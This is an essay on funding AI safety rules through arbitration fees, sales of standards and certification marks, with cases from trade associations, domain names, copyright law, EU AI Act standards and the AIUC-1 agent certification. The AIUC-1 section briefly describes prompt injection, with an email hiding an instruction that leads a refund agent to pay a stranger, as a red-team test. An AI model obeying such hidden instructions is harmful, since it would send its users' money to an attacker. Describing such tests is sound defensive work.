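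Fees alone did not cover the system's costs when Bernstein studied it. The arbitrators heard cases and wrote opinions without pay, and membership dues subsidised the rest. Executives at most trade associations told her that their arbitration programmes lost money or earned very little. The grain association's maximum fee was only $10,000 then, so its finances may have improved since, but the arbitrators and other members originally subsidised the published rulings.

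These rulings also have a narrower role than a court's precedents. The arbitrators cannot change the association's trade rules, but they can report that a rule is failing. In a 1992 case they suggested that a committee consider defining "due diligence" more precisely, to prevent similar disputes. Member firms vote on any amendment, with one vote each. By 1996 they had amended the grain rules 58 times, often only to make the wording clearer.

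*Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein 2001) found that arbitrators in the cotton trade relied little on past rulings. A board that settles disputes between merchants and textile mills sends its opinions to both groups, with the parties' names removed. Its predecessors in the 1920s sometimes treated earlier cases as controlling, but by 1955 the board had declared itself not bound by them. The Memphis Cotton Exchange issued 92 decisions between 1944 and 1991. Only one mentioned an earlier case, because a party had raised it, and the arbitrators gave it no weight.

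Members nevertheless wanted to know what the tribunals had decided. After one brief opinion, 33 members obtained the full record of the case. In 1967 the chairman of a large cotton company wrote to ask for the name of a seller who had used a crop failure as a reason not to deliver. Traders benefit from knowing who breaks promises, which is a reason to pay for publication even when a ruling adds nothing to the rules.

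Bernstein attributed some of the consistency of cotton rulings to long-serving arbitrators. One merchants' representative sat in 17 of the board's 27 cases between 1978 and 1996. The trade rules also leave arbitrators less to decide, because they mostly set fixed deadlines and formulas instead of requiring what is "reasonable". *Comment on Bernstein* (2001) disputes her description of the arbitrators' reasoning as "formalistic", citing a rule that directs some of them to industry custom. If the objection is right, outsiders cannot learn all of cotton law from the rulebook.

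The diamond club doesn't fit the theory well. It could fine, suspend or expel members, so it could presumably have made them pay for written opinions too, but its arbitrators gave no reasons. The club kept even the existence of a case secret if the loser paid promptly. If he did not pay within ten working days, the club displayed his picture on its premises, and diamond exchanges abroad heard about it. Withholding reasons protected arbitrators from complaints about their reasoning and made complicated cases hard to predict, which encouraged dealers to settle. Of about 150 complaints a year, only 30 to 40 went to judgment.

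Associations can therefore afford to publish the reasons for their rulings, but they do not always want to. Cotton and diamond traders relied mainly on written rules and shared customs, while grain traders used rulings to find out which rules needed fixing. An association of AI developers could likewise start by agreeing on a testing rule, without waiting for a dispute to produce one.

### Whether arbitrators follow earlier rulings

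A published ruling becomes a precedent only if later arbitrators take notice of it. Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler, a Swiss arbitrator and law professor, reviewed roughly 190 international commercial awards for *Arbitral Precedent* (2007) and found that about 15 per cent cited other arbitrators' awards. Mark Weidemaier reported in *Judging-Lite* (2012) that US arbitrators in employment cases often wrote reasoned awards but relied mostly on court decisions. This supports the view that private judges borrow many of their rules from public ones. They will have less to borrow in AI safety disputes, because courts have decided few cases about AI testing.

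In sport, by contrast, Kaufmann-Kohler found that nearly every recent award of the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a private tribunal in Switzerland, cited earlier ones. In doping cases, 1,269 citations connect 383 of its decisions. Ioannidis, who writes on sports law, concludes that the court's panels in practice treat earlier awards as binding without saying so, although no rule requires it. He wants the court's governing body to declare openly that precedent is binding.

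Several features of sport probably explain this. Athletes generally have to accept the court if they want to compete, so it gets a steady supply of cases, and sports organisations help to fund it. The court also interprets the same texts repeatedly. A ruling on what counts as an athlete's negligence under the common anti-doping code is useful in the next doping case, whatever the sport, whereas a commercial arbitrator may be interpreting a contract that nobody else has signed. AI arbitration would produce more useful precedents if many vendors promised in their contracts to meet the same testing standard than if each drafted its own promise.

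### Domain names

Disputes over internet addresses show what shared rules and compulsory publication can achieve. Suppose somebody registers an address containing a well-known brand and offers to sell it to the brand's owner. The registration contract requires the holder to accept a dispute policy adopted in 1999 by ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names. The brand's owner can file a complaint with any provider ICANN has approved. The owner must show that the address is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. A panel can cancel the registration or transfer the address, but cannot award damages.

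WIPO, the largest provider, has long charged $1,500 for a case covering up to five addresses with one panellist, who receives $1,000 of the fee. The complainant pays the fee, but if the address holder asks for three panellists, the two sides share a higher one.

WIPO publishes its domain-name decisions in full, unlike its ordinary awards, because ICANN's policy requires publication except in unusual cases. The requirement covers every approved provider, so none can win business from the others by offering secret rulings. Landes and Posner expected competition to eliminate written opinions, but ICANN's requirement prevents that here.

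WIPO also publishes a free digest of its panels' views, whose 2017 edition draws on nearly 1,000 decisions. It covers, for example, how panels treat websites that criticise a brand. Panellists working for rival providers cite it, so WIPO pays for research that helps its competitors. WIPO can probably tolerate this because it handles more than 6,000 cases a year and itself benefits from clear answers, much as a dominant company might pay for a standard that smaller ones copy. It also has a large income from patent and trademark services, which an ordinary arbitration firm lacks.

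The system's weakness is that the complainant alone chooses the provider. Unlike an ordinary arbitrator, a provider that wants more cases needs to please only the trademark owners. *Fair.com?* (2001), by the Canadian law professor Michael Geist, examined more than 3,000 cases. Complainants won about 82 per cent of the time at WIPO and 83 per cent at its main rival, but only 63 per cent at eResolution. eResolution handled about 7 per cent of the cases and closed later that year.

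Geist also found that complainants won 83 per cent of cases with a single panellist, usually chosen by the provider, and 60 per cent of those with three, where the parties have more say. Part of that difference must come from the cases, since a holder with a good defence is more likely to pay for a larger panel. Differences between cases also affect the comparison between providers, so although the figures are consistent with forum shopping, they cannot show how many decisions would have gone the other way before a different provider. In AI contracts, it matters who drafts the clause, because a vendor that picks the same forum in thousands of contracts is far more important to that forum's income than any single customer.

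### Disputes with online platforms

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, funds its own tribunal, the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. In 2019 Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board, and in 2022 it promised another $150 million. The trust makes it harder for Meta to punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the board's funding, though the board still depends on Meta for future contributions.

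Meta's Oversight Board publishes its reasons, and its charter calls earlier decisions "highly persuasive" in similar cases. In 2023 it received about 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions. With so few decisions, it can influence Meta's conduct only through general rules. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on a particular post and respond publicly to its policy recommendations, but it may reject the recommendations. Other companies can copy the rulings for free. None joined the board in its first five years, and there is little evidence that they treat its decisions as precedents.

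The European Union instead normally makes platforms pay outside bodies to resolve disputes. Under its Digital Services Act, users can challenge a platform's decision, for little or no fee, before a private body that a national regulator has certified. According to the European Commission, these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned 52 per cent of the platform decisions in the cases they closed. Their rulings do not bind the platforms. The Act requires the bodies to report statistics every year, but not to publish each ruling.

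One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, started with a $15 million grant from the Oversight Board's trust and charged platforms about €95 per case. That fee may cover a quick decision about a deleted post but leaves little for a detailed explanation. Users choose which body to approach, so the bodies have a commercial incentive to favour users, whereas a forum chosen by vendors has an incentive to favour vendors. Regulators can revoke the certification of a body that gives in to this incentive.

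### Arbitrating a broken AI safety promise

AI companies are already moving towards arbitration, largely because it is private. JAMS, a large American provider, introduced special rules for AI disputes in June 2024. Writing for JAMS, Abbott (2025) explains in *AI Innovation Is Accelerating, But Oversight Is Fragmented* that these rules protect algorithms and training data with a confidentiality order unless the parties agree otherwise. JAMS proposes arbitrators with experience of AI disputes, and if both sides ask, independent experts can examine the system in a secure environment. *The Case for Keeping AI Disputes Out of Court* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, recommends arbitration to AI companies because it is private. It cites a court order that made OpenAI hand over a training dataset, although the court kept the data under seal.

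An arbitrator's published ruling can explain what a testing promise means without revealing confidential data such as the model's code. But a company that chose arbitration to avoid public scrutiny is unlikely to volunteer to publish the ruling.

Suppose a vendor sells a pharmacy chain a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. In the contract, the vendor promises to run every new version through a 500-question test and to hold back any version that gives dangerous advice on more than five questions. The vendor later rewrites the chatbot's standing instructions to make its answers shorter, and skips the test. The shorter answers leave out the warnings about combining medicines. The pharmacy chain runs the questions itself, counts 30 dangerous answers, takes the chatbot offline and claims $400,000 in losses. The vendor replies that the underlying model is the same, so there was no new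 version to test.

An arbitrator might reject this defence because the promise concerned the advice customers receive, which new instructions can change as much as a new model can. The pharmacy would then recover the losses it could prove. At the grain association's rates, the two sides would have paid the forum $20,000 between them.

Many other contracts probably contain the words "new version". If the arbitrator's explanation saved 100 companies $10,000 each, it would be worth $1 million to them. If preparing it for publication cost $15,000, the forum would need to collect only 1.5 per cent of that value to cover the cost. But it cannot bill those companies, and the vendor and the pharmacy already know the result. The vendor may also fear that customers will recognise it even in a redacted ruling, and the pharmacy could agree to keep the ruling unpublished in exchange for faster payment.

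The best time to agree on publication is therefore before a dispute arises. A group of pharmacies could insist on the same testing clause and on publication of redacted rulings, because each would learn from the others' cases. A single small customer would struggle to get these terms from a large vendor.

Even a well-publicised ruling affects only companies that have made a promise. A rival that advertises "responsible AI" without mentioning a test gives an arbitrator almost nothing to enforce. If arbitration becomes strict, cautious lawyers may advise vendors to promise less.

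### Automated arbitrators

AI could remove much of the cost of writing reasons. AAA-ICDR (the AAA and its international division) offers an AI arbitrator that started with two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The system summarises each side's case, the parties check the summary, and the system drafts an award that a human arbitrator revises and finalises (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Early tests reduced time by 20 to 25 per cent and cost by at least 35 per cent, according to the AAA. Akin's *International Arbitration* is more optimistic, projecting 30 to 45 days for a case that would usually take 60 to 75.

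A start-up makes bolder claims for its service, Arbitrus.ai. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) say in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* that it reduces the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. They tested it on 100 hypothetical cases and found no invented material, no incomplete answers and two sources that did not support the point. But they are selling the product, and hypothetical cases have no losing party with money to spend on finding the system's weaknesses. Broyde and Mei (2024) argue in *Don't Kill the Baby!* that American arbitration law lets parties choose an AI arbitrator by contract, and they call for studies that compare AI with human arbitrators.

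If software reduced the cost of preparing the chatbot ruling from $15,000 to $500, the forum would need to capture only 0.05 per cent of the ruling's value to cover that cost. A forum might then publish reasons just to attract clients. The main obstacles to publication would then be the vendor's wish for secrecy and the forum's loss of hearings that a clear ruling makes unnecessary, because cheaper drafting would change neither.

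Automation also gives a forum a way to profit from old rulings without publishing them. The AAA trained its system on the reasoning in more than 1,500 of its own construction cases. Clients may get quicker and more consistent decisions as a result, and rivals cannot copy the unpublished rulings. The AAA therefore captures a larger share of the rulings' value, but a builder who wants to avoid a dispute still cannot look up the rule.

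A forum could instead sell answers in advance. Gandall and colleagues imagine a legal system in which anyone can ask a machine whether an action is lawful and get the same answer it would give in a later case. The chatbot vendor could have asked whether new instructions required a new test. Arbitrus.ai does not offer this, because advising one party before a dispute might breach the American ban on biased arbitrators. If the law allowed it, paying clients would have less need for published precedents, and everyone else would not have access to the rule.

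### People who signed no contract

Suppose one of the pharmacy's customers passes the chatbot's advice on to her father, who takes two medicines together and ends up in hospital. He has no contract with the vendor, so he cannot use its arbitration clause and the clause does not bind him. He and the vendor could still agree on an arbitrator after the injury, but whichever expected to lose could refuse every candidate. The father will probably have to go to court, where the earlier ruling would help him show that the vendor skipped its test. If that ruling is confidential, he may never learn it exists.

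Sending him to an industry tribunal could create a different problem, because an injured person has good reason to want a judge from outside the industry. JD Supra reports a case in which plaintiffs blamed a product of the agricultural company Cargill for a serious injury. After a long fight over whether the claim belonged in arbitration, it went to the grain association, whose arbitrators and appeal panel both found for Cargill. The plaintiffs asked a court to set the award aside, alleging bias and a lack of relevant expertise, but the court refused. Cargill may have deserved to win, but the association's current rules require arbitrators to work for its members.

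The system for resolving domain-name disputes suggests how people without a contract could bring claims. A trademark owner has no contract with the person who registered the address, but can bring a case because that person accepted the dispute policy in advance. An app store or a licensing authority could similarly require AI vendors to accept claims from anyone their products injure, while leaving injured people free to go to court. A domain-name panel can only cancel or transfer an address, but this tribunal would also need to award damages, obtain the vendor's test records and hear witnesses about how the injury happened, which would cost far more than $1,500 a case.

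## Selling copies of the standard

Fees for settling disputes come in only after something has gone wrong. A much older way to fund rules is to write them first and sell the document. At a standards body, volunteers, mostly specialists whose employers pay their salaries, agree on a text. The body's staff run the meetings and edit the drafts, and the body owns the copyright and charges for copies.

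Donated labour greatly reduces the amount a standards body must recover from sales. In the earlier example, ten AI developers needed a testing standard that cost $2.4 million to write. If the volunteers' employers absorbed $2 million of that, the standards body could recover the remaining $400,000 by selling 2,000 copies at $200 each. A national electrical code can easily sell that many because contractors and inspectors all need one. A standard that matters to only ten companies would have to cost $40,000 a copy if each bought one. Each developer would gain $500,000 from using the standard, so it would still be worth buying at that price unless there were a cheaper way to get the rule.

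### What a competitor may copy

There is usually a cheaper way, because copyright protects an author's wording but not the underlying rule. In Baker v. Selden (1879), the US Supreme Court held that other people could use a bookkeeping system that Charles Selden had described in a copyrighted book. Similarly, a rival of UL cannot reprint UL's chapter on pressure cookers, but it can write its own requirement that a cooker withstand five times its maximum design pressure. A court might not protect even UL's original sentence, because there are so few ways to state such a requirement.

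The cost of rewording limits what a standards body can charge. If an engineer and a lawyer could restate a standard for $10,000, few developers would pay $40,000 just to learn what it requires. Rewording a long technical document used to be slow, skilled work, which gave publishers some protection. A language model can now produce a draft in minutes, though an expert still has to check that no requirement has changed.

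A reworded standard, however, has no official status. Auditors check a company against the numbered clauses of a particular edition, and purchase contracts cite that edition, so a company that must prove compliance needs the official text. Copies therefore sell best when a customer, insurer or legislature insists on the official document.

Copyright protects some parts of an AI test much better than others. The chatbot vendor in the arbitration example promised to hold back any version that gave dangerous advice on more than five of 500 medical questions. A rival can adopt the limit of five for nothing, but it cannot reproduce the 500 questions without permission. It must pay for them or write its own, and the questions probably cost far more to write than the limit cost to set. But selling the questions also makes them more likely to leak into training data.

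### American codes that become law

When a legislature adopts a standard, every affected business has a reason to buy a copy, but everyone can also argue that they should be able to read it for free. The statute usually gives only the document's name and edition, which is called incorporation by reference. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law and the Pro Codes Act* (2025), federal courts for decades weighed competing arguments about what happens to a standard's copyright once it is incorporated.

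Peter Veeck, who ran a website about north Texas, bought the model building codes of a non-profit, the Southern Building Code Congress International (SBCCI), for $72. He posted them as the law of Anna and Savoy, two towns that had adopted them. In Veeck v. SBCCI (2002), a majority of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with him, holding that a model code enters the public domain as a town's law once the town enacts it, although SBCCI keeps its copyright in the code as a model.

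The dissenting judges worried about SBCCI's income. The majority answered mainly that the building industry wants uniform rules for its own reasons and would go on writing them without copyright. It added that SBCCI could sell extras, such as commentary on the code. But the majority distinguished laws that enact a whole code from laws that merely refer to an outside standard, which left open whether most technical standards would keep their copyright.

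The next major case concerned standards of that kind. ASTM, which writes standards for materials and testing, sued Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that had posted incorporated standards online. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which publishes the National Electrical Code, and a society of heating and cooling engineers joined the suit. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered whether the posting was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. It avoided deciding whether incorporation ends a copyright. Judges weigh four factors in fair use cases: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market.

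In 2018 the D.C. Circuit sent the case back for a closer look at each standard. The lower court then found that the non-profit could post 184 of the 217 disputed standards in full, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that ruling in 2023. *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, summarises the ruling as protecting the non-commercial publication of incorporated standards as fair use.

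The standards bodies had little evidence of lost sales. Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for 15 years, yet the bodies offered no economic analysis showing that the posting had harmed their market. ASTM's sales had risen during that time. NFPA's sales had recently fallen, but they normally rise and fall as new editions are published.

A suit against UpCodes, a company that posts building codes online, tested whether a business may do the same. SBCCI's successor, the International Code Council, brought the suit, and in 2020 a federal judge in New York accepted that people may freely post codes that have become law. He left open whether UpCodes had posted only the adopted text or had also included parts of the model codes that no government had enacted.

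The Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, issued a preliminary ruling in ASTM's own suit against UpCodes on April 7, 2026. UpCodes had posted ten ASTM standards in the versions that the 2018 International Building Code incorporates. ASTM had since updated nine of them, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). The court refused to order UpCodes to take the standards down while the case continues, because it found that UpCodes will probably succeed with its fair use defence.

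LawNext's *Third Circuit rules that UpCodes publication of incorporated building standards is likely fair use* (2026) explains that the judges found that ASTM publishes its standards to inform industry of current best practice, while UpCodes publishes the same words to inform the public of the law. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* objects that the court confused UpCodes's stated mission with the actual purpose of its copying. This objection is reasonable, because a contractor who reads a free copy on UpCodes may want exactly what a paying ASTM customer wants.

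The Third Circuit called the evidence on lost sales equivocal. *When standards become law fair use kicks in*, by the law firm Reed Smith, describes this factor as roughly even, because people in the industry want the latest guidance and UpCodes posts old versions.

These findings do not show that free copies are harmless, because ASTM's sales might have grown faster without the postings. The rulings also depend on the statute citing an older edition than the one on sale. A standards body that revises its work often can lose control of the old edition and still sell the new one. AI safety tests go out of date quickly, which might help sell new editions, but a company that only wants to satisfy the law needs the old edition, which it can read for free.

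### The Pro Codes Act

Standards bodies have also asked Congress for help. Under the proposed Pro Codes Act, a standard would keep its copyright after incorporation into law as long as its publisher made it available free on a public website. The publisher could require readers to open a free account, provided it did not misuse their personal information (BillTrack50, 2025). Anyone who accused a publisher of breaking these conditions would have to prove it.

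An earlier version of the bill left committee but fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House in July 2024. Members introduced the current House bill in June 2025, and four senators introduced one in the Senate on March 19, 2026. A House subcommittee held a hearing on April 21, but neither bill had left committee by June 2026.

Standards bodies disagree about the bill. NFPA supports it and already lets the public read its codes free online, so the condition would cost it little. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME, 2026) opposes it, and at the hearing called it "a mandate that picks winners and losers" because it would force non-profits to give away work they now sell. The Association of Research Libraries' *Libraries Oppose the Protecting and Enhancing Public Access to Codes* (2026) also opposes the bill, but argues that it would interfere with libraries'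 efforts to give the public access to the law.

The bill might also change less than either side expects. It would contradict Veeck, in which the court held that adoption put the text in the public domain. But the D.C. and Third Circuits relied on fair use, which presupposes that a copyright exists. Unless Congress also restricted fair use, UpCodes could argue that the newer rulings still protect it. But the publisher's free website would weaken UpCodes' claim that the public needs another copy.

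### European standards and the Court of Justice

The European Commission asks private bodies to write standards that support a law, and lists the finished ones, called harmonised standards, in the EU's Official Journal. The national members of CEN and CENELEC, two of these bodies, sell the texts.

In 2018 Public.Resource.Org and an Irish non-profit, Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards related to toys and chemicals. The Commission refused in order to protect CEN's commercial interests. *Is it really all about the money* traces the non-profits' argument to the earlier James Elliott case, in which the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. On March 5, 2024 the same court annulled the refusal, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure.

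The Court did not abolish the copyright, although its legal adviser, the Advocate General, had proposed to exclude it. CEN-CENELEC (2024) stressed this the same day. The non-profits' lawyers predicted "a full reset of the European Standardisation System", Euronews (2024) reported. Both reactions make sense, because a right to read a document does not include a right to republish it, but a publisher earns less from its copyright if readers can get the text free from the Commission.

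The ruling also led to a dispute with the international bodies ISO and IEC, whose texts many European standards reproduce. Both sued the Commission in December 2024. According to the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24* (2025), they argue that the Commission should have consulted them before disclosing their standards, and that it never assessed whether the public interest in harmonised standards extends to international ones.

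The Court of Justice went further on April 21, 2026, in a case about cigarettes. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation wanted the authorities to check filter cigarettes against EU limits on tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide. The law required the authorities to use ISO's measurement methods, which the EU had not published. A Dutch court had criticized the methods because they took too little account of the part of the filter that a smoker covers.

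The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the foundation must have free access to those standards and that the EU must bear the cost of providing it (*Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026). The case established a right of access for other readers, but the foundation lost its main point because it had seen the ISO standards and so could not insist on a different method.

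The case also shows why free access matters, since a high price excludes the readers most likely to look for faults. Cigarette makers can treat ISO's prices as a business expense. Someone who wants to know whether the test is sound has no such budget and earns nothing from the answer.

CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC welcome Court of Justice judgment confirming the current approach* (2026) again emphasised that the Court had left copyright protection untouched. Clarke-Williams's *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* (2026) noted that ISO might still have to open many of its standards to the public.

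In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standards. It would write the Court's rulings into legislation and create online repositories where anyone could read, for free, standards developed under EU law. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission also expects its changes to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to examine the proposal.

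### Whether free access would end the funding

IPWatchdog's *As 'Pro Codes Act' is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats to Standards Development System* (2026) quotes Keith Kupferschmid, head of the Copyright Alliance, who sees "a grave risk" that standards bodies without effective copyright could no longer produce high-quality codes. The American record only weakly supports this fear, because the court cases involved unofficial copies, often of old editions. An official European repository would hold the editions that companies currently use to comply, so it could affect sales much more. Bodies with income from membership fees or training would suffer less than those that rely mainly on sales.

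Critics reply that the public should not have to pay to read rules that bind or protect it. This is a strong objection to charging readers, but it leaves open who should pay instead. Orgalim, which represents European technology manufacturers, has asked for a "financially viable" solution for access.

One compromise is to let people read a standard on screen for free but charge for copies they can download and annotate. *CEN and CENELEC's response to the Single Market Strategy* (2025) accepts the principle of "free readability" while insisting on the two organisations' copyright. Engineers who use a standard every day would probably still pay for a convenient copy. People who consult it once would pay nothing, but few of them would have bought it anyway. The compromise works less well for researchers who want to search hundreds of standards at once.

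### The standards for the EU AI Act

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Experts from national standards bodies draft the standards, and the experts' employers generally pay for their time. The EU gives some funding to the European standards bodies and to ANEC, a consumer organisation. ANEC's experts have contributed to the first standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

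The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. In October 2025, with none finished, CEN and CENELEC allowed the committee to skip the final vote on a standard if national members had supported the draft in an earlier consultation. Comments from that consultation would then wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This saves time, but if a consumer group spots a weakness, companies may still rely on the weak text until the revision appears.

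CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on July 12, 2026. It describes a quality management system, the procedures and records a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI systems. The standard took legal effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A draft on risk management went out for consultation in May 2026, and standards on cybersecurity, record-keeping and other subjects are due to follow.

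The delay has affected the law itself. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Money from sales does little to prevent such delays, because it arrives only after publication and goes to the publishers rather than to the volunteers, who draft the standards alongside other jobs.

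iTeh Standards sells EN 18286 as a PDF for immediate download (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Because the Commission has listed the standard in the Official Journal, the 2024 ruling should also allow anyone to request it from the Commission for free. The proposed repository would make this much easier, but it has no legal basis yet. A small company can therefore probably avoid paying if it knows to ask the Commission and can wait for a reply.

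Suppose a hiring system rejects a nurse's application, and she suspects that its maker never checked it properly. She has no reason to buy a standard on quality management. If she can read it for free, she or her union can find out which checks and records the maker should have, and ask whether they exist. But she can't learn from the standard whether the maker follows it.

Readers with free access to the finished text still can't see who shaped it. According to the European Ombudsman, an organisation that complained to the office had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on JTC 21. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on November 27, 2026 for more transparency in how these standards are developed.

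Europe has many makers of high-risk AI systems, so selling them copies of a standard could still bring in useful income. Selling copies is far less promising for a test of whether the most advanced models would help someone make a pathogen, because only a handful of developers need such a test. If the EU paid the $400,000 for one and put it in an open repository, the standards body would recover its costs without selling copies. But European taxpayers would pay for a test that developers and governments everywhere could use for free.

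## Giving the text away and selling certification

A standards body can also give its text away and charge companies that want to prove they comply. Anyone may copy the requirements, but only a company that pays the fee and whose model passes an independent test may display the certification mark.

### What trademark law protects

The owner of a certification mark uses it to vouch for other companies' products, whereas an ordinary trademark shows who made a product. Under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark law, the owner can sue a company that uses the mark without permission. In return, the owner must control how others use the mark, may not sell goods that carry it, and may not discriminate against an applicant whose product meets the standard. An owner who breaks these rules can lose the registration.

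The ban on discrimination partly answers Tyler Cowen's worry that cooperating firms would shut out newcomers. A group of AI developers that owned a safety mark could not lawfully withhold it from a new competitor that passed the test, although the group could still write a test that suited its own members.

In the earlier example, Birch could still copy Alder's test for free, but Cedar, which skipped it, could not display the mark. Certification can therefore pay the author and expose companies that don't comply, if buyers look for the mark.

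### When a company will pay for the mark

A vendor gains from certification if

G > F + K,

where G is the extra profit from higher sales or better contract terms, F is the fee, and K is the additional cost of meeting the standard. The table uses invented figures for one year. It assumes that the mark raises sales by 4 per cent and that half of each extra dollar is profit.

| | Large vendor | Small vendor |
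|---|---|---|
| Sales before certification | $40 million | $2 million |
| Extra profit (G) | $800,000 | $40,000 |
| Fee (F) | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of complying (K) | $340,000 | $90,000 |
| Net result | $400,000 gain | $110,000 loss |

For a small company, one customer who insists on certification can matter more than any discount. Waiving the fee would not persuade the small vendor, which would still lose $50,000. But if a hospital offered it a $400,000 contract on condition that it got the certificate, the $200,000 profit from that contract would leave the vendor $90,000 ahead even if it paid the fee.

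K includes only work that the vendor would not otherwise have done. A vendor that already tests its product carefully has little to add, so careful vendors will tend to apply first. Their certificates give buyers useful information, but the standard has barely changed their behaviour.

The fees must also pay for the standard's upkeep. If the author spends $40,000 of each fee on testing, $20,000 is left. If upkeep of the $2.4 million testing standard costs $912,000 a year, as in the earlier example of rapid ageing, the author would need 46 certified vendors to cover it. With only ten AI developers, each would have to pay about $91,000 a year on top of the cost of its own tests. The largest developers could easily afford that, but they would need a reason to want the mark.

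### Underwriters Laboratories

UL, the safety organisation behind the pressure-cooker standard, found buyers who gave manufacturers such a reason. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected wiring for fire insurers at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. The next year he opened a small laboratory there with insurers' money. It became Underwriters Laboratories in 1901 and published its first standard, for fire doors, in 1903.

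Manufacturers paid UL to test samples, but a good sample does not guarantee that the factory will keep making the product the same way. From about 1906, UL inspectors visited factories, and manufacturers bought UL labels for their goods. A small factory needed fewer labels, so it paid less than a large one. By the late 1910s, income from manufacturers had largely replaced the insurers' subsidy.

Few householders would have read a laboratory report on a lamp. Most of the demand for testing came from insurers, city electrical inspectors and large shops, each of which could make an untested product hard to sell. OSHA's early workplace rules named UL and one other laboratory as approved testers. In 1988, after a smaller laboratory sued, OSHA opened testing to any laboratory that met its conditions.

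Competitors such as Intertek, a British company that uses the ETL mark, now certify products against UL's standards. UL therefore loses some of the income from certifying to its standards, but it still has a large business. A non-profit, UL Standards & Engagement, writes the standards and lets registered readers view them on screen for free. A separate company, UL Solutions, does the testing. It had revenue of $2.87 billion in 2024, about a third of it from continuing services such as factory inspections. The non-profit received more than $900 million that year by selling shares in UL Solutions to the public.

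UL is good evidence that selling certification can fund rule-writing for a long time. It is weaker evidence that certification can start without outside help, because insurers covered UL's early losses, and inspectors with legal powers later created much of the demand.

### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, is trying something similar for AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as issuing refunds or writing code. It launched its standard, AIUC-1, in 2025. The text is easy to find and reuse. For example, Adversis, a firm with no connection to AIUC, offers a free reference guide to the standard called *Navigate 51 Requirements Across 6 Principles*.

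The six principles are data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Some requirements are optional, but Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1*, a favourable account by a member of the consortium behind the standard, notes that all seven on data and privacy are mandatory. The security requirements cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. The reliability requirements cover answers the agent invents and actions it should not take. The society requirements cover misuse, including help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons.

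AIUC has itself benefited from free rules. According to Resilient Cyber, every requirement in AIUC's standard matches part of an existing standard, and AIUC adds detail where those standards do not cover agents. NIST and several non-profits had therefore already paid for part of the work.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes a January 2026 revision that clarified existing requirements and added controls for voice agents. Frequent revision suits a fast-moving technology, but it means two vendors certified in the same year may have met different requirements. Fin, whose customer-service agent is certified, advises buyers in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* to check which version the auditor used.

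Joe Sigman works for Schellman, a firm that audits against the standard. In *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) he describes the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC compares the vendor's policies, records and technical safeguards with the standard and identifies gaps.
2. AIUC helps the vendor close the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with realistic threats and records how it responds.
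4. An auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms.

A refund agent, for example, might receive an email containing a hidden instruction to pay a stranger. The testers would see whether it sent the money, and the auditor would check that somebody at the vendor was responsible for handling such failures. The certificate lasts 12 months, but the vendor must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it. UL similarly returned to factories because a product can change after it passes.

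Prices are harder to find than requirements. Fin's guide gives the timetable but no fee. BSI, the British standards body, audits the vendors' operational controls, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* directs interested companies to get in touch. A small vendor therefore cannot easily work out in advance whether certification is worth the cost.

Several well-known companies have obtained certification. The accounting firm KPMG put an AI agent through more than 900 tests, and KPMG names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other certified companies. According to CFO Dive, KPMG's agent interviews staff by voice to collect their expertise. CFO Dive also quotes a KPMG executive as saying that the certificate "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

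KPMG was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to get a certificate. Fieldguide (2026) announced that it was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work to do so, and BlackLine called itself the first certified "agentic financial operations platform" (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Being first gives a vendor an advantage over its rivals, but the tenth vendor in a category only matches the other nine. Later applicants will therefore come mainly because buyers have started to reject uncertified products.

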